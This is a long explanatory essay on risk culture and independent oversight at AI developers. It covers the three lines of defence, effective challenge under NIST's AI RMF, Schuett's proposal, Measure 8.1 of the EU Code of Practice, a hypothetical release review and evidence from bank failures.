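# Risk culture in organisations that build AI: lines of defence, effective challenge and independent oversight

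## What risk culture means and why builders need a check

The people who build an AI system know it best. They chose the data, watched earlier versions fail and remember which tests they cut short. They also have the most to gain from releasing it. A release can bring them a bonus, a promotion or a rise in the value of their shares, and they want their months of work to succeed. These incentives can bias their judgement even when they act in good faith. An engineer who has spent a year on a model will tend to read an ambiguous test result as a pass, and a manager who has promised a launch date has little reason to ask for the result to be checked again.

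The usual remedy is to have a system reviewed by people who did not build it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends this in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in 2023. The framework's central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), asks for regular assessments by internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both. NIST reasons that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. A firm can follow this guidance using only its own staff, provided that they did not build the system under review.

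A second look achieves little if the builders withhold awkward results or if nobody has to respond to the reviewer's objections. Whether that happens depends on risk culture, the shared habits and incentives that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on risk.

Organisations that build AI vary widely in size. A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models and can afford whole risk departments. Many more are small firms that build a narrow system or adapt a frontier developer's model to a task such as sorting job applications or summarising medical notes. In a company of ten, the person who would check the work may well have done much of it. NIST intends its framework for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, and much of the difficulty in applying it comes from that breadth.

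### Where the idea comes from: bank supervision after 2008

Bankers and their supervisors were the first to develop the concept of risk culture. In April 2014 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from some two dozen countries, published guidance to help supervisors judge the risk culture of large financial institutions. In its announcement, the FSB (2014) called weaknesses in risk culture a root cause of the global financial crisis because they led to compliance failures.

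The consultation draft of the FSB's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013) cites two scandals as well: the "London whale", a JPMorgan trader whose positions lost the bank about six billion dollars in 2012, and the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on figures that the banks themselves submitted. The draft also repeats a 2009 definition from the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, which describes risk culture as the norms of behaviour that determine a group's ability to "identify and understand, openly discuss and act on" its present and future risks. An organisation can fail at any of these steps. A team may understand a flaw but never raise it in a meeting about the launch date, or it may discuss the flaw at length and still launch without fixing it.

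The final version of the FSB's framework gave supervisors four indicators of risk culture, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014): tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. The 2013 draft explains what the FSB meant by each.

*Tone from the top* concerns the board and senior management, whose conduct has to match the values they profess. Under the draft, a supervisor can check whether the board tracks how quickly management deals with problems raised by internal audit, whether it uses succession planning to reduce the influence of dominant personalities, and whether unusually profitable parts of the business face credible questions about the balance of risk and return. The last check applies rather well to AI, since objections cost the most and meet the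 most resistance when they concern the model with the best commercial prospects. The FSB saw a role for outside directors from industries such as healthcare and nuclear energy, where safe conduct is part of the job. It also warned that a good tone at the top is "far from sufficient", because staff also follow the example set in the middle of the organisation.

*Accountability* means that employees at every level understand the firm's approach to risk, can do their part, and know they will answer for their actions. In an AI company, this would include the researcher who decides that an odd result is noise.

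*Effective communication and challenge*, which the draft called "effective challenge", is about how a firm makes decisions. People should be able to offer a range of views and test current practice, and a critical attitude should count in an employee's favour.

*Incentives* covers pay, promotion and everything else that employees can gain or lose. Under the FSB's earlier principles on pay, which the draft takes as a foundation, an employee's compensation should reflect the risks he or she takes on the firm's behalf, including risks that have not yet led to losses. A bonus for meeting a launch date does not reflect those risks, because the firm pays it before anyone can know what the system will do in use.

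The FSB told supervisors to consider the four together, and it declined to define a "good" or "bad" culture. It wanted them to ask why the same kind of finding kept recurring at a bank, and to take the answer to the board early. One supervisor said in Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* (2014) that the approach "looks like supervision did decades ago with its emphasis on people".

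The FSB asserted in its announcement, without demonstrating it, that culture was a root cause of the crisis. The *Risk culture interim report*, by researchers at the London School of Economics, found no consensus on what risk culture is or how to manage it. The researchers thought it highly likely that one organisation can have several risk cultures, and they saw no ideal among them. At an AI developer, for example, a research group may be frank about failures while a product group is not, and an average across the two would not accurately describe either group.

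There is some evidence that the term refers to something real. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* applied a scale from Macquarie University to 113 business units in three large banks, two headquartered in Australia and one in North America. Staff in units with stronger scores generally spoke up more and manipulated controls less. This is a correlation, and the influence could run either way, since employees who see colleagues get round controls have good reason to rate the culture poorly. Later work on measuring culture faces the same problem.

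### NIST's version for AI: GOVERN 4.1

In a 2020 statute, Congress directed NIST to produce its *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST drafted it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to its pages on the framework. The framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and each function into numbered outcomes. Risk culture comes under GOVERN 4, which concerns teams' commitment to "a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". Its first outcome, GOVERN 4.1, calls for policies and practices that foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI systems.

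This instruction gives little detail. NIST provides more in the Playbook, an online companion in which it explains each outcome and suggests actions. Under GOVERN 4.1, NIST describes four arrangements.

NIST's guidance begins with lines of defence, in which separate teams are responsible for development, risk management and audit. NIST acknowledges that this may be impractical for smaller organisations. It suggests that their leadership build a strong risk culture by other means, such as "effective challenge", in which experts question important design and implementation decisions and have the "authority and stature" to change them. The guidance then turns to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system under stress to find out how it fails. NIST wants red teams to consist of outside experts or of staff who are independent of the builders. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers, meaning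 insiders who report what they perceive as serious problems with an AI system.

NIST describes the relation between effective challenge and lines of defence in two ways. Its explanatory text treats effective challenge as a substitute for lines of defence in firms too small to have them. Its list of actions makes effective challenge the goal for every firm, with the three lines, model audits and red-teaming as ways to reach it. The second description is more useful, because a large developer can draw three lines on its organisation chart and still have nobody able to overturn a decision. A firm of ten is too small for three lines, but it can give one respected engineer the right to stop a release. Red-teaming alone does not guarantee effective challenge either, because it can produce findings that nobody is required to act on. Whistleblower protection is for cases where challenge inside the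 firm has failed or become too dangerous to attempt. NIST's word "perceived" matters here, since an employee who has to be proved right before the protection applies would be wise to keep quiet.

The Playbook presents effective challenge as a way to reduce workplace risks "such as groupthink", a term the psychologist Irving Janis made familiar in the 1970s. Groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group value agreement so highly that they stop testing their assumptions. Each keeps their doubts private and takes the others' silence for consent. A small team that shares a mission, a deadline and a large stake in the company is a likely place for it. In the Playbook, NIST also suggests that legal, compliance and risk staff take part from the start of the design process, when changes are still easy to make and nobody has yet staked their reputation on the plan.

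A reviewer is independent to the extent that the people under review cannot affect her pay, her promotion or her access to information. A colleague from the next team has a little independence, and an auditor who reports to the board has more. An outside assessor may have a good deal, though less if the developer pays her and can decline to hire her again. Under GOVERN 4.2, NIST advises that impact assessments consider conflicts of interest and undue influence related to the team under assessment.

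Much of this comes from banking practice. The first reference NIST lists for GOVERN 4.1 is the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk, in which US bank supervisors gave their own definition of effective challenge. NIST's guidance also overlaps considerably with the FSB's indicators. NIST says that senior leadership sets the tone for risk management, wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and suggests policies that "incentivize" a safety-first mindset. It is much vaguer than the FSB on incentives, and nothing under GOVERN 4.1 deals with pay.

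The larger difference is that the FSB was writing for supervisors who can question a bank's directors and read its internal reports, while NIST was writing for firms that may adopt whichever parts of the framework suit them, and it has no mandate to inspect them. AI inside a bank is a partial exception, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating AI that includes a component on internal audit and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). (The document uses "super intelligence" where older ones use "artificial intelligence". A recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) NIST also offers no data under GOVERN 4.1 on whether firms that follow the advice build safer systems,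 and the case for it rests on experience in other industries.

The 2023 wording was still in force in October 2026. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove from the framework references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) reports this instruction and notes that a revision is in progress, with the Playbook to follow. GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, is the obvious candidate for change. GOVERN 4.1 may well stay the same, because none of the three subjects concerns lines of defence or effective challenge. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin of 22 October, announced a draft with updated sections on risk culture, but that draft covers information and communications technology risk across an enterprise and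 does not replace the AI framework.

### From an objection to a decision

A critical mindset has to be applied to actual decisions. At frontier developers, the rules for those decisions are usually in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. The decisions are made at release gates, points at which training, internal use or public release may go ahead only after a named person or body approves it. NIST describes the parts of a release gate without using the term. It expects an initial "go/no-go" decision once a firm has mapped a system's context and risks. Under GOVERN 5.2, it also suggests policies for approval, conditional approval and disapproval, and for the early retirement of systems whose risks exceed what the organisation can reasonably mitigate.

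Boards and the public see little of how a company handles risk, but they can get assurance, an evidence-backed statement that risk controls are adequate and working. Its value depends on how people handled problems earlier. Suppose that a company's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that gives real help with building a biological weapon. A new model scores just under the line, but the testers ran out of time before trying their strongest prompts. Somebody has to say so, somebody with standing has to ask whether the result still holds, and the person deciding on approval has to be willing to wait for the answer. If the testers say nothing, the approval and the statement to the board will both be wrong, even though the paperwork is in order.

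A small firm can use a simple version of the same checks. It may require one named person who did not write the code to approve each release, with the reasons recorded on a single page. NIST adds, under GOVERN 1.5, that smaller organisations without a full governance programme can use an incident response plan to deal with system failures, abuse and misuse. Such a plan applies only after something has gone wrong, so it cannot replace approval before release.

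## Three lines of defence in an AI company

NIST lists lines of defence first in its guidance on a safety-first culture. The idea comes from the audit profession, and the standard account is *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), a position paper by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association. The paper starts from a common problem in large companies, where risk specialists, compliance officers, quality inspectors, fraud investigators and auditors all work on risk. Unless somebody divides the work between them, several will cover one risk while nobody covers another. At worst, the IIA wrote, they end up in an "ongoing debate about whose job it is" to do a given task.

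### What each line does

The first line is the managers who run the business. They own the risks their work creates, so they must find, assess and limit those risks day to day and fix any control that fails.

Management sets up the second line to help these managers and to watch them. It usually includes risk management, compliance and financial control. Its staff write the risk framework, train people to use it, check whether managers follow it and warn them of new dangers. They report mainly to senior management, though in some industries the compliance staff report directly to the board. The IIA acknowledged that second-line staff "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board, because they belong to management and can change the controls themselves.

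Internal audit is the third line. Auditors examine how well the managers and the risk staff do their jobs, and they report to both the board and senior management. The board belongs to none of the lines, because the IIA regards it as one of the parties the lines serve. Outside auditors and regulators can act as further lines, although they usually gather less information than the company's own staff.

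A third group is needed because people in the first two have a stake in how their own work is judged, which is clearest after a failure. A manager who reports a flaw in her product is reporting on her own work, and a risk officer who overlooked the flaw has to explain his own lapse. The auditor did neither job and loses nothing by describing what went wrong in both.

### What changed in 2020

In July 2020 the IIA renamed its scheme the Three Lines Model. The IIA (2020) said it dropped "defense" from the title because decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves.

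The revised text also loosened the boundaries between the lines. In 2013 the IIA held that risk management is normally strongest with three separate and clearly identified lines, and it accepted combining them only in exceptional situations, especially in small organisations. The revised text treats the lines as roles rather than parts of an organisation chart. One team, or even one person, may have both first-line and second-line roles. A company may still separate them, for example by having its chief risk officer report directly to the board, and the law requires such arrangements at some financial institutions. But the IIA repeats that second-line staff who take part in management's decisions are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to.

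The IIA kept internal audit separate from management. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its budget, and can meet the chief audit executive without management present. Auditors have unrestricted access to people and data. They take no part in management's decisions and do not give assurance on activities they recently ran.

This looser scheme suits companies with few staff, but a company in a hurry can also use it to justify letting the people who build a model do the monitoring as well. That would blur the lines, and a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that blurred lines were part of the reason the three lines had failed in banking, according to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*.

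In September 2024 the IIA made a smaller change, updating the paper to match the glossary of its new audit standards. In 2020 it had defined assurance as "independent confirmation and confidence". The new definition is a statement meant to raise stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's controls when compared with "established criteria". An auditor therefore needs criteria to judge the controls against. Regulators supply many of these for a bank, but in an AI company the nearest equivalent is often the safety framework, which the company wrote itself.

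### Schuett's version for AI companies

NIST does not explain who should be in which line at an AI company. Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, tried to work this out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The model was already common elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no mention of it in the big technology companies' securities filings, and no public information suggesting that research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind used it.

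Schuett puts research and product development in the first line. Responsibility passes down from the executive who runs research or product development to the heads of wider areas, such as reinforcement learning. The lowest level is the senior researcher in charge of a project at a research lab, or the manager of an individual AI product at a big technology company. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's responsibility between two people, since each may then feel less accountable. People in the first line identify risks, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and reduce them, for instance by retraining a model or restricting access to it. They also keep the board informed.

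The second line contains the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, and a chief risk officer is responsible for the whole risk management process. Big technology companies already had risk teams in 2022, but Schuett observed that these dealt mostly with risks to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. He would have them cover harm to society too. A new team just for AI risk could make it unclear who was responsible for what. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only advise, and to the first if they are responsible for ensuring that the company complies with the law.

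Schuett thinks AI companies should arguably not assign the second-line role to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams. These teams seem a natural fit, but they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. Another reason for caution is that a safety researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has built part of the product. If she then certifies that the refusals work, she is checking her own work, whatever her team is called.

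The third line is internal audit. Auditors might test whether the company complies with laws and its own principles, look for risks that everyone else has missed, or examine how the three lines work. Big technology companies had audit departments that paid little attention to AI's effects on society, while research labs usually had no audit department.

The first of three benefits Schuett expects from the model is that it would close gaps in coverage. A gap can open because nobody is responsible for a diffuse risk, because two teams each assume the other is dealing with it, or because the person responsible lacks the time or expertise. Schuett finds it plausible that such gaps contributed to some of the cases rated moderate or severe in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, but he admits that no public data shows this. A sceptic could still argue that the gaps are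 rare or minor.

He also expects the model to improve risk practices, because auditors would find procedures that look sound on paper but fail in use. He considers this one of the best arguments for it. Companies might object that they already take the most care when the stakes are highest. He grants that this may be true in obvious cases but would not rely on it in others.

The last benefit is that an internal auditor gives the board its own source of information. Most outside directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee. The board can act on what the auditor reports, for instance by replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety. External auditors could supply some of this information, but they may lack context, the company may withhold sensitive research from them, and they usually see the company only at one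 point in time.

Schuett concedes that the evidence for the three lines model is thin. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk in any industry. The closest research covered only internal audit, and included a survey at 37 multinational companies in Germany in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The survey measured what managers believed, and a recent audit gives a manager reason to feel safer. Schuett calls his discussion theoretical, leaves out risk culture as a factor, and concludes that the model is no "silver bullet". He argues more modestly that some failures in risk management will go unnoticed unless it is somebody's job to look for them.

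### Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice

Schuett was writing about a structure that companies might choose to adopt. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing these risks at every level of the organisation, from the board to the operational teams.

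The measure lists four responsibilities. Three correspond closely to the three lines, and the fourth is the board's. The measure also describes an optional arrangement. If a company adopts it, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will presume that the company has fulfilled the measure.

| Responsibility | Nearest equivalent in the IIA's model | Who has it in the arrangement described | Lighter terms for small and mid-sized companies |
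|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | Mainly one board member |
| Ownership | First line | Executives who run research or product development, and the operational managers under them | None |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | At least one executive, with no restriction stated on that person's other duties |
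| Assurance | Third line | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the arrangements itself |

The rule on monitoring is the strictest part. The executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce it, such as research and product development. In 2020 the IIA allowed the same person to have first-line and second-line roles. The Code rules this out, but only for companies that want the benefit of the presumption. A signatory that put its head of research in charge of monitoring would not automatically break the Code, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that its division of responsibilities was clear and suitable.

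Separate executives may still have the same financial interest in a launch. The drafters dealt with incentives elsewhere, in Measure 8.3 on risk culture.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters more than it would in a bank because thorough tests of a large model are expensive to run. A risk team that cannot afford its own tests has to accept the research team's results.

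The lighter terms help few companies. The chapter covers only providers of the most advanced models, and its chairs drafted it on the assumption that there would be between 5 and 15 of them. A ten-person firm that builds a medical summariser on another company's model would not normally be covered. The terms are meant for the rarer case of a small company that has trained a frontier model, and they relax its obligations considerably. The same executive can apparently run research and monitor its risks, and the board can take the place of an audit department, although its members may have no independent source of information about the work they are assessing.

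### Who has signed, and enforcement since August 2026

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act but can show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Meta had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

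The list does not fully show which companies have accepted Measure 8.1. Some companies on it do not make models advanced enough to carry systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the safety chapter is optional for these companies, and the list does not show which of them signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have clearly accepted the measure, because the chairs cited models from all three as examples of what the chapter covers.

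Companies that fell short faced no penalty for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, demand information, seek access to models and have them recalled, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). At the end of July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its work matched the Code. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These inquiries do not establish whether either company's division of responsibilities satisfies Measure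 8.1.

It was also unclear for some time what would satisfy Measure 8.1. Signatories had been working under it for more than a year when the Commission published a legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on 28 October 2026, almost three months after the power to fine began. The analysis concentrates on Measure 8.1, where clarification was most needed, and includes a detailed checklist for companies.

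### One release, followed through the three lines

A hypothetical frontier developer has signed the Code, is large enough to keep all three lines separate, and plans to release a new model on 1 June. Its safety framework includes a set of 100 hacking tasks. If a model solves 40 or more, the company may sell it only with extra safeguards.

The head of research owns the risk. One of her research leads runs the tests, and the model solves 31 tasks. She proposes to release it without the safeguards.

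The chief risk officer's staff now have to decide whether 31 is a fair measure of what the model can do. They read the logs of the 69 failures instead of relying on the summary, and find that in 20 of them the model was still making progress when a 30-minute time limit cut it off. They repeat those 20 tasks with a four-hour limit, using their own computing budget. The model solves 12 of them, which brings the total to 43. Under Measure 4.1 of the Future of Life Institute's text of the Code, the company's safety margin has to account for tests that understate what a model can do, so the company should have allowed for this from the start.

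At this point the head of research can withdraw her proposal, the chief executive can turn it down, and the board can overrule them both. Whether the chief risk officer can also stop the release depends on the company's own rules. Measure 4.2 forbids a signatory to proceed unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it does not specify who must make that determination, and the monitoring executive's duties under Measure 8.1 do not include a veto. Without a further rule from the company, the chief risk officer could only advise. The imagined company's safety framework requires the chief executive, who controls the release gate, to get the chief risk officer's written agreement. If they disagree, the question goes to the board's risk committee.

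He withholds his agreement. The head of research accepts the new score, and her team spends three weeks on safeguards, which include allowing only vetted customers access and monitoring their requests for signs of an attack. The risk staff test these measures, the chief risk officer signs, and the chief executive approves the release for 22 June. By that day the company must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies its view of the risks, lists the conditions that would make that view invalid, and describes how it made the decision.

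In October the internal auditors choose this release for review. They compare the records with the safety framework, interview the testers and ask where the 30-minute limit came from. They find that the company used the same limit for two earlier models, both still on sale, and that nobody on the risk staff read the logs either time. The auditors report this to the board's audit committee, and the board tells management to repeat the old tests. If either model now scores above 40, the company will have to revise its report to the AI Office and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

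The auditors had no power over the June release, and under the IIA's model they should not have had any. An auditor who had signed the approval in June could not have given the board an independent opinion of it in October. But keeping auditors out of the approval also delays their scrutiny. Schuett mentions a complaint from other industries that internal audit intervenes too late. The complaint is partly justified for AI, because a dangerous model can do its damage in the months before an audit.

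### The arithmetic of independence

The two earlier models got past the research team and the risk staff because both groups relied on scores from tests with the same time limit. A simple calculation shows how much a shared error like this can weaken the lines of defence.

Suppose a company has three checks that each miss 20% of flaws. If the checks fail independently, then out of 1,000 flaws, 200 get past the first check, 40 get past the second, and 8 (0.8%) get past all three.

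Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one blind spot that all three share. Of the 1,000 flaws, 100 lie in the blind spot and every check misses them. Each check also misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine, and these misses are independent of one another. The number that gets past all three is

100 + 900 × (1/9)³ ≈ 101,

or about 10%. Each check still misses 20% of flaws, exactly as before, yet more than twelve times as many get through.

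More checks of the same kind would hardly help. In the second case, 111 flaws remain after two checks, the third check catches only 10 of them, and a fourth would catch about one more. A different kind of check would help much more. Replacing the third reviewer with an equally skilled outside tester, who also misses 20% of flaws but whose misses are unrelated to the blind spot, would cut the number that get through from 101 to about 22.

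If the audit, the third check, takes place months after release, only two checks protect the public on release day. Those two let through 4% of flaws if they are independent and about 11% if they share the blind spot.

These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, because a company seldom learns about the flaws that everybody missed. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the company fixes every flaw that a check finds. Still, the three lines in an AI company could plausibly share blind spots. All three may rely on one set of test questions, or on the same unexamined belief that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Schuett repeats a criticism of the three-lines approach from research on banks, that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it and fail to realise this. A risk team can reduce shared blind spots by reading raw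 logs and designing some of its own tests, if it has the access and computing power that Measure 8.2 is meant to secure.

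## How the three lines performed in banks

Banks have used the three lines for at least as long as any other industry. According to Schuett, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, suggested a similar approach in 1999. He also cites a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 96% of financial institutions had the model. It is hard to evaluate because hardly any banks without it remain for comparison. Researchers have instead compared banks whose risk departments differ in strength. Their results mostly concern the second line and the board, with very little on internal audit.

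### Stronger risk departments and smaller losses

The most detailed of these comparisons is by Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a paper that the *Journal of Finance* published the following year. They started with the 100 largest US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) at the end of 2007 and kept the 72 with publicly traded shares, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets. From annual reports and regulatory filings for 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts about each bank:

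- whether it had a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
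- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

The researchers combined the six measures into a risk management index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives the weights from the data instead of having researchers choose them. A high score indicates a prominent risk officer and an attentive board.

The study measured tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5% of trading days in each year. Across the sample, it was 4.7%. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4% lower tail risk the next year. In comparisons of the same bank over time, the reduction was 13.2%. These are modest improvements, equivalent to a fall in the average loss on a very bad day from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%.

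The differences were larger in the financial crisis. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008, and a score one standard deviation higher on the index went with 10.6% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these effects. Smaller holdings of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis may not explain them. Banks with strong risk departments appeared to hold fewer of these securities in an initial analysis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed more fully for bank size.

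Strong risk departments may reduce risk, or cautious banks may simply have both low risk and strong risk departments. To investigate, Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 learned from their losses and strengthened their controls more than other banks. The hardest-hit banks' risk-control scores stayed lower than other banks' over the next decade and rose no faster, which suggests that a fairly fixed business model or risk culture shapes both the risks a bank takes and the controls it sets up.

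The link between the index and tail risk held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of a culture that never changes. It also held when they predicted each bank's score from the rise in scores at other banks of similar size after 1998, which should have had little to do with that bank's own appetite for risk. They conclude that shifts in risk appetite cannot explain the whole result, but admit that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

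Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) asked whether it matters who the risk officer reports to in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Among 372 US banks, those with a risk officer on the executive board had no better share returns in the crisis than the others. Reporting lines did seem to matter in a smaller group of 85 mostly larger banks. Those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest between July 2007 and December 2008, after adjustment for other differences. Where the risk officer reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower.

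These gaps are large, but they come from seven banks that reported to the board and six that reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could account for much of either gap, and Aebi and colleagues had no valid way to test for causation. They also estimated that banks with a risk committee had worse returns than banks without one unless the committee met at least about seven times a year. The average committee met four times.

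Neither study suggests that shareholders reward caution in good years. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher share returns only during the crisis, and Aebi and colleagues warn that a stronger risk officer may cost a bank some profit in normal times. A board that strengthens its risk department may therefore wait years for any visible benefit.

### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. The law worked somewhat like an experiment, because some banks already had both when it passed in July 2010 and others had to create them.

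*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed in the two groups, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed. But banks that had to add a risk committee reduced their risk no more than those that already had one, and the study found weak evidence that adding a risk officer increased risk. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also found no evidence of a causal effect.

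The researchers also tried to compare banks just above each threshold with banks just below it, since these should be alike in most other ways. This did not work for risk officers because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) explained on a Columbia Law School blog.

This null result conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli less than it seems to. Under their broader definition, every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, so by then the differences in their index came from the officer's rank and pay and the work of the risk committee. The Dodd-Frank study tests whether creating the post helps. Together, the two studies may mean that a risk officer reduces risk only if the bank gives the officer real standing. A sceptic could argue instead that a bank's culture determines both its risks and its controls. Forcing the bank to hire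 a risk officer would then change nothing, and risk officers of any rank would explain little of the earlier correlation. The published evidence does not settle which reading is right.

There is some evidence that appointing a chief risk officer can lead a bank to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reports that banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers. The researchers think the new officers favoured these products to maximise returns for a given level of risk. The researchers also suspect "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances afterwards. Kim Pernell told the University of Toronto that the new post may have led other managers to think someone else was already dealing with risk, which gave them less reason to police themselves.

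### JPMorgan, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on JPMorgan's "London whale" losses in March 2013. The traders worked in the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The second line measured and reported the breaches, but nobody forced the traders to cut their positions.

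One of the limits was on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst few days. When the office exceeded this limit in January 2012, the bank adopted a new model developed by an analyst in the office, and the estimate fell by about half. The bank's model reviewers had approved the change, although the model relied on staff copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. Another measure soon projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the projection as "garbage", but the eventual loss came close to it. Internal audit criticised the office's risk practices at the end of March, a week after the head of the office had ordered the traders to stop trading.

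Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune, could not pay for bets it had made with borrowed money. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the firm's report that July. The business that served Archegos had its own first-line risk team, whose head had previously worked in sales and dealt with Archegos as a client. In the second line, the credit risk department had set a limit of $20 million on the potential loss from Archegos, but by the summer of 2020 it estimated that loss at more than 20 times the limit.

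Both teams knew of the breach but let the business spend months negotiating for more collateral while Archegos kept postponing the conversation. In the weeks before Archegos collapsed, Credit Suisse even returned some $2.4 billion to it. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020. The lawyers found no fraud, but they described staff who failed to grasp the danger or to press the matter with their superiors, in a risk department that cost cuts had left short of experienced people.

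At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, much of the second line was missing. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 found that the bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, while interest rates were rising fast and its bonds were losing value. When the bank's models showed a breach of its limits on interest-rate risk, management changed the assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which made the reported breach smaller. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and was not adjusted for risk. In 2022, Fed supervisors had criticised the board, the risk department and internal audit, all of which were meant to check management.

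### A false sense of security, or a weak second line?

The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after the LIBOR scandal, had already made the harshest criticism of the model in 2013. Besides the blurred lines, it blamed the low status of risk, compliance and audit staff compared with colleagues who brought in revenue. The commission thought the three lines had created a "wholly misplaced sense of security". In its view, banks followed the procedures but nobody exercised judgement, and responsibility was so diffuse that it was hard to hold anyone to account. Schuett quotes Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya, who also argue that no one is really in charge when several people are.

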